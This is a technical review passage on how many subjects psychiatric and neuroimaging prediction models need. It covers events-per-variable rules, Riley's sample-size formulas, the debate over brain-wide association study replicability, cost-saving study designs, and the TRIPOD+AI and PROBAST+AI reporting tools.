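Researchers need subjects to build a model, to measure its accuracy, and to get a result that replicates in another sample. A sample can be large enough for one of these purposes and far too small for another. With 300 patients, a team can measure the accuracy of a finished model to within about 6 percentage points, but it would typically need almost three times as many to estimate the weights of ten predictors reliably.

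### Subjects per predictor

The traditional rule for building a model is to have at least ten events per variable. The events are the people in the smaller outcome group, and the variables are all the predictors researchers consider, including any they later drop. The Berlin study of obsessive-compulsive disorder had 59 non-remitters and 31 clinical predictors, or 1.9 events per variable. The antipsychotic models of Chekroud and colleagues, with 217 predictors, had about two. Hieronymus and colleagues had almost 50 events per variable, with 33 predictors.

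Counting only the predictors in the final model makes a sample look more adequate than it is. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of appendicitis in children, had 27 events and a final model with three predictors, which gives nine events per variable. But the researchers had picked one of the three from four candidates by looking at the outcomes, so they had examined six predictors, which gives 4.5 events per variable.

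The rule of ten also takes no account of how strong the signal is. Richard Riley and colleagues proposed a calculation that does, in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. Their main formula for yes-or-no outcomes is

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here p is the number of weights to estimate, and R² is roughly the share of the variation in outcome that the model will explain in new people. S is the shrinkage factor, and its recommended minimum is 0.9. At that value, the predictors' effects in new people are about 90% as large as they seemed in the training subjects.

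The formula comes from working out how much of a model's fit is luck. The improvement in fit over a forecast of the average risk for everyone is

G = −n × ln(1 − R²/S)

where R²/S is the inflated R² in the training subjects. Each useless predictor adds 1 to G on average, so chance contributes about p, and the share that is real is S = 1 − p/G. Solving for n gives the formula. With 20 predictors, 1,700 people and an R² of 0.10, G is about 200, and 20 of that is luck.

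The table gives the number of people needed for S = 0.9. The accuracies assume two equally common outcomes and normally distributed scores.

| R² in new people | Equivalent accuracy | 5 predictors | 20 predictors | 217 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59% | 870 | 3,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.10 | 63% | 420 | 1,700 | 18,400 |
| 0.20 | 69% | 200 | 800 | 8,600 |

Most of the psychiatric models that held up in careful tests fall between the first two rows. Chekroud and colleagues used 217 predictors but had less than a tenth of the 18,400 training patients the table gives for that number. At an R² of 0.10, the 119 patients in Berlin would be enough for only one predictor.

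Researchers have to guess R² before they start, and small studies are a poor guide because their estimates tend to be too high. A team that expects an R² of 0.20 and gets 0.05 will have recruited less than a quarter of the people it needed.

Riley and colleagues add two further criteria. The model's R², rescaled to have a maximum of 1, should be at most 0.05 too high in the training subjects, and the sample should be large enough to estimate the overall outcome rate precisely. The study needs the largest of the three resulting sample sizes. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a review, gives an example with 19 predictors, an outcome rate of 18.5% and an R² of 0.356. The criteria give 378, 488 and 232 people, so the study would need 488. That is fewer than five events per variable, because the signal is strong. With an R² of 0.10 and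 equally common outcomes, the main formula gives about 42 events per variable, over four times the traditional minimum.

### Why the formula does not fit penalised models

The formula assumes an ordinary regression, which estimates every weight freely. Ridge, lasso and the elastic net shrink the weights, so p overstates their flexibility. Ridge regression shrinks the weight on each principal component to a fraction of its ordinary regression value, and the sum of these fractions is the effective number of free weights. In the earlier example with two brain volumes, the fractions were 90% and 50%, so the model was about as flexible as one with 1.4 free weights.

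The difference is very large when features far outnumber subjects. The formula gives a required sample of 2.6 million people for the 30,628 connections in the Berlin study. But a ridge model fitted to 80 patients has at most 79 effective weights, and far fewer with a strong penalty.

Using the effective number in the formula does not solve the problem, because that number depends on λ, which is hard to choose well in a small sample. The formula is also meant to prevent weights that are too large, whereas a penalty can make them too small.

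Some teams use the formula anyway and add a margin. *Development and validation of a screening model for lung cancer* calculated a sample size of 1,868 people for 22 predictors, then added 10% as a judgement that machine learning may need more data.

A better option is to train the same model on increasingly large subsets and check whether accuracy is still rising. For the 33 predictors that Hieronymus and colleagues used, the formula gives about 2,800 people at an R² of 0.10. Yet training their ensemble on 384 patients instead of 4,384 lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, or 5 points on the three held-out trials.

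### Measuring a finished model

Once a model is finished, the number of predictors no longer affects how many people are needed to test it. A few hundred are enough to measure its accuracy fairly precisely, but checking calibration can take far more. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) considered a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which affected 1.8% of patients. They calculated that testing it would take at least 9,835 people, 177 of whom would have the outcome, because estimating the calibration slope required that many. The slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones, and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme, as they are when a model has overfitted.

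The lung cancer study used a simpler rule of at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without. In the psychosis imaging studies, an average of 26% of people at high risk developed psychosis, so meeting this rule would take about 390 people at high risk for the test set alone, four times as many as the average study had in total.

A team with few subjects has too few to set many aside for testing. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* advises using all of them to build the model and estimating its performance by resampling, for example by refitting it to random samples of the same subjects. Resampling does not show how well the model would perform in another clinic.

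### The dispute over brain scans

The number of subjects needed for a repeatable result has been most disputed in brain-wide association studies, which relate differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or symptoms. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three data sets with about 50,000 people in all, whereas the typical neuroimaging study has about 25. Its main analysis covered 3,928 children from the ABCD study and 41 measures of demographics, cognition and mental health.

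They first correlated one brain measure at a time with one outcome. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that replicated was 0.16. With 25 people, chance alone could move a correlation by 0.52 in either direction, so two small studies could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Marek and colleagues then counted how often a significant correlation was significant again, in the same direction, in a second sample of the same size. This happened about 5% of the time with samples of fewer than 500 people and 25% of the time with samples of 1,964. Both samples have to reach significance, so the replication rate is roughly the square of the chance that one of them does. A rate of 25% therefore means that a single study of 1,964 people would detect such a correlation only about half the time.

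Stricter significance thresholds lower the replication rate further. To remain significant after correction for the tens of thousands of tests in a brain-wide search (p < 10⁻⁷), a correlation in 500 people has to be at least 0.24. None of the replicated correlations was that large, so almost any correlation that passes must be an overestimate. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 four times out of five would take 9,500 people at this threshold, compared with 2,200 at p < 0.05.

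Models that combined many brain measures did better. The best one predicted crystallised intelligence, which includes vocabulary and reading, with a correlation of 0.39 in new people. But even with around 2,000 training subjects, they overfitted. Across outcomes, correlations averaged 0.46 in the training subjects and 0.17 in the replication sample. Results were stronger for cognitive tests than for mental health questionnaires, and for functional scans than for structural scans.

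Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, accepted that single correlations need large samples but disputed the conclusion about combined models. They pointed out that a correlation in the training subjects is not a valid estimate of accuracy. When they shuffled the outcomes so that there was nothing to predict, the correlation in the training subjects was still about 0.5, while the cross-validated correlation averaged zero.

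Researchers used scans of 1,003 young adults from the Human Connectome Project to predict age and five cognitive measures. With ridge regression, samples of 75 to 500 were enough for five of the six outcomes. The standard was an 80% chance of a significant result in the first sample and an 80% chance of replicating it in a second sample of the same size. With the algorithm Marek and colleagues had used, three of the six outcomes met this standard.

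In their reply, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on the ABCD data, with a much wider range of outcomes.

| | Spisak and colleagues | Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults aged 22 to 35 | Children aged 9 to 11 |
| Sites | 1 | 21 |
| Scan time per person | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Outcomes | Age and 5 cognitive measures | 32 cognitive and mental health measures |
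| Models | 6, from functional connectivity | 64, half from connectivity and half from cortical thickness |
| Replicated | 5 of 6 with 75 to 500 people | None with 75, 14% with 500, 31% with 1,000 |

These sample sizes are for training only, and each model also needed an equally large replication sample. With 1,000 training subjects, 44% of the connectivity models replicated, compared with only 19% of the cortical thickness models.

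Much of the gap comes from the choice of outcomes. The five cognitive measures were correlated with one another, and general cognitive ability is among the easiest outcomes to predict from a brain scan. Predictions of it also replicated in the ABCD data, with 200 training and 200 test subjects.

Prediction accuracy also depends on the dataset. Predictions of cognitive ability were about 40% weaker in ABCD than in the Human Connectome Project. The Human Connectome Project's longer scans may explain part of this gap. Repeat measurements of a connection in the same person correlate at 0.79 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.48 in ABCD. A connection's correlation with an outcome shrinks with the square root of this reliability, so ABCD's noisier scans alone would weaken that correlation by about 22%. If whole models behave similarly, this would account for roughly half of the drop. The rest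 could come from the children's age, ABCD's 21 sites or the families' more varied backgrounds.

A sample of 500 people missed 55% of the relationships found in a sample of 1,000. This comparison is firmer than the 31% figure, because some of the other 69% of relationships may not exist, and then no sample would be large enough to find them.

The two groups also disagree about cross-validation, though less than it seems. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues reply that cross-validation is a test on held-out people, so its results naturally agree with those from a second held-out sample. They add that published correlations, mostly between 0.25 and 0.9, look more like their own results in training subjects than those in new people, which should not be the case if researchers had cross-validated properly and published every result.

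A model trained on few people also predicts worse, so the average result of many small studies underestimates what a large study could achieve, even without bias in testing or reporting. Single correlations do not have this problem, because their errors cancel out when researchers pool the studies.

Both sides agree that searching for single correlations takes thousands of people, while a model that combines many features can replicate with a few hundred if the trait is strongly related to them. They also agree that researchers must measure accuracy on people whose data did not shape the model, and that selective publication inflates results from small samples. Both see a place for small studies that follow changes within the same people or test an intervention. They disagree on strategy. Spisak and colleagues would try many new measures in smaller studies and scale up the promising ones,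 whereas Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues would plan for typical effects in diverse populations, because studies planned around the largest effects miss most of the others.

The reply is more relevant to psychiatry than the optimistic analysis, which had no psychiatric symptoms among its six outcomes. Symptoms were harder to predict than cognition in the larger data sets. But the participants were volunteers from the general population, most of whom had few symptoms. Differences between patients and healthy people can be larger, so the numbers do not apply directly to studies of diagnosis.

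### Effects that replicate but are too small to use

Spisak's group later extended the analysis to diffusion imaging, which traces the brain's wiring. In *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues (2025) tested 58 outcomes from the Human Connectome Project with five ways of measuring the connections. With up to 425 subjects for training and the same number for replication, 21 outcomes (36%) replicated with at least one of the five measures. The average for a single measure was 28%, a fairer figure for a team that chooses its measure in advance.

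Findings for lasting traits such as reading ability and muscle strength replicated much more often than findings for passing states such as emotions (50% versus 19%). This is discouraging for predicting mood, which fluctuates, from brain wiring that changes slowly. Findings for anger and life satisfaction did replicate, but with correlations of only about 0.15.

Kotikalapudi and colleagues argue that larger samples would not help with the other outcomes, since a model that needs more than about 400 training subjects to replicate will probably explain less than 2% of the variance. For a yes-or-no outcome with groups of equal size, 2% corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%. This is a good reason not to treat replication as the goal, but it does not quite settle whether larger samples would help, because a model's accuracy also rises with training data. A model that explains 2% of the variance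 after training on 425 people might explain more after training on 10,000.

A finer brain atlas slightly reduced the number of subjects needed, even though it raised the number of possible connections from 3,486 to 13,041. In a second data set, the share of outcomes that replicated rose from 42% to 47%, and the average sample fell from 228 to 217. The increase is only one outcome out of 19, but these results give no sign that more features always require more subjects.

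### Study designs that need fewer people

Researchers can also increase the correlation by choosing whom to scan. A weak correlation is roughly proportional to the trait's standard deviation in the sample, so a sample with many very high and very low scorers gives a larger correlation than a random one. The number of people needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation.

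Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, tested how the choice of subjects affects the number needed by drawing different samples from large data sets. To detect the relationship between age and grey matter volume with 80% replicability, they needed about 200 people if most were near the middle of the age range, but fewer than 100 if they favoured the youngest and oldest. In the ABCD data, favouring subjects with extreme scores strengthened 72% of the relationships they examined, including those with cognition and psychopathology. For more than half, it cut the required sample by a factor of at least 1.8.

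A clinic could use this approach by giving a cheap questionnaire to many people and scanning only those with extreme scores. The approach is harder to use for treatment response, because nobody knows at the time of the first scan who will recover. Blood samples make this easier, because researchers can freeze one from everybody and later analyse only those from the patients who did best and worst. Accuracy measured in extreme cases will overestimate accuracy in ordinary patients, many of whom fall in the middle, so the final test still needs a representative sample.

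Scanning people repeatedly can also help. In data from older adults, Kang and colleagues found that a second scan more than doubled the strength of the relationship between age and grey matter, while further scans added little. But in the ABCD data, adding follow-up scans often weakened the relationships between brain structure and behaviour. Poor sleep, for example, can change a child's test score from one visit to the next while hardly affecting brain volume, so the relationship within each child is weak. Standard models average this with the stronger relationship across children. Estimating the two separately avoids most of this weakening.

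Another option is to scan each person for longer. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) examined 76 outcomes in nine data sets, including one of people with depression. For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total scan time (the number of people multiplied by the minutes per person), so doubling the minutes per person improved accuracy about as much as doubling the number of people.

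Beyond that, adding people improves prediction more than lengthening scans. Part of the prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/(nT), where n is the number of people and T is the scan time per person, but another part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so longer scans don't reduce it. With 200 people and 14-minute scans, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores was 0.33. Increasing the scan time to 58 minutes raised it to 0.40, whereas increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45.

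Longer scans can still be better value, because every new participant has fixed costs. Suppose scanning costs $1,000 an hour and each person costs another $500 to recruit and assess. A budget of $300,000 pays for 450 people at 10 minutes each or 300 people at 30 minutes each, and the second option gives twice the total scan time. If following a patient through treatment costs $5,000, lengthening scans from 10 to 30 minutes reduces the sample by only 6%. Ooi and colleagues found that, averaged over many scenarios, 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective, costing 22% less than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy.

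Longer scans improve the features, but they do not make up for a small test set. Pretraining models on larger data sets might also reduce the number of subjects needed, but it has brought little benefit for predicting psychiatric outcomes so far.

### How current psychiatric studies measure up

In *Prediction models for longitudinal trajectories of depression and anxiety*, Fairweather, Fraser and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies that predicted the course of these disorders over 1 to 12 years. Where they could calculate events per variable, it ranged from 0.64 to 4.34. They compared these figures with minimums of 20 for statistical models and 200 for machine learning, based on recent guidance, but noted that no threshold is firmly agreed. The study with the most events per variable would still have needed almost five times as many events to reach 20.

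Dividing patients into several courses of illness makes the shortage of subjects worse, because the smallest group limits what a model can learn. In one German study, only 18 patients had the severe course, fewer than the model's 20 predictors. More predictors did not reliably help. In a Dutch study, a model with 18 biological measures did worse than one with five personality traits.

Fairweather and colleagues rated all nine studies at high risk of bias, and only one study had discussed whether its sample was large enough. Some of the models used penalties, so a low number of events per variable does not prove that they overfitted. But none of the new models had passed a test on outside data, which could have been evidence against overfitting.

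Martinotti and colleagues reviewed machine-learning studies of psychosis imaging, each with between 19 and 274 people at high risk. Most of the studies selected features but used ordinary cross-validation. One study in Basel reported 84% accuracy in 21 people, but 16 of them developed psychosis, so predicting psychosis for everybody would have been 76% accurate. The same group later pooled 73 people from Basel and Munich, used nested cross-validation, and reported 80% accuracy across the two sites.

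The review nevertheless rated 80% of its studies as high quality. It used a scale for cohort studies that gives stars for recruitment, control of confounders and follow-up, but not for having enough subjects per feature. A high rating on such a scale is therefore weak evidence that a prediction model is reliable.

Sample sizes vary much more in research on choosing antidepressants. The studies that He and colleagues reviewed had from 49 to 77,226 participants, but every study with more than 5,000 used only clinical data. Large samples are available mainly for measures with few features.

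The range is wider still in bipolar disorder. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models in Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Bipolar Disorder* (Tay, Zhang and Sim, 2026) covers 40 studies with between six and 20,000 participants. AUCs for predicting relapse ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than chance, to 0.98. Several of the smallest studies had many hours of phone calls or sensor data from each person. That can be enough to learn how one patient's speech or movement changes between episodes, but data from six people cannot show whether the same changes would predict an episode in someone else.

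### What the guidelines require

The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, whether they used regression or machine learning. They should describe how they used the data, including whether they divided it, "considering any sample size requirements". They should also specify every step of model building, including tuning, and how they validated the model internally. If the data come from several clusters, such as hospitals, they should explain how they handled differences in performance between them. Readers could usually tell from this information whether the researchers selected features before or after splitting the data. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow it completely and still have far too few subjects.

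In *PROBAST+AI*, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) describe a companion tool for judging whether a study is sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, the tool's analysis section covers whether the sample was large enough, how researchers validated the model and handled missing data, and what they did to prevent leakage and overfitting.

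*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that a single poor section is enough for a poor overall rating, so careful recruitment and diagnosis cannot make up for an inadequate analysis. But development and evaluation are rated separately, so a model built on too few patients can still get a good rating for its evaluation if another team tests it properly on a large new sample.
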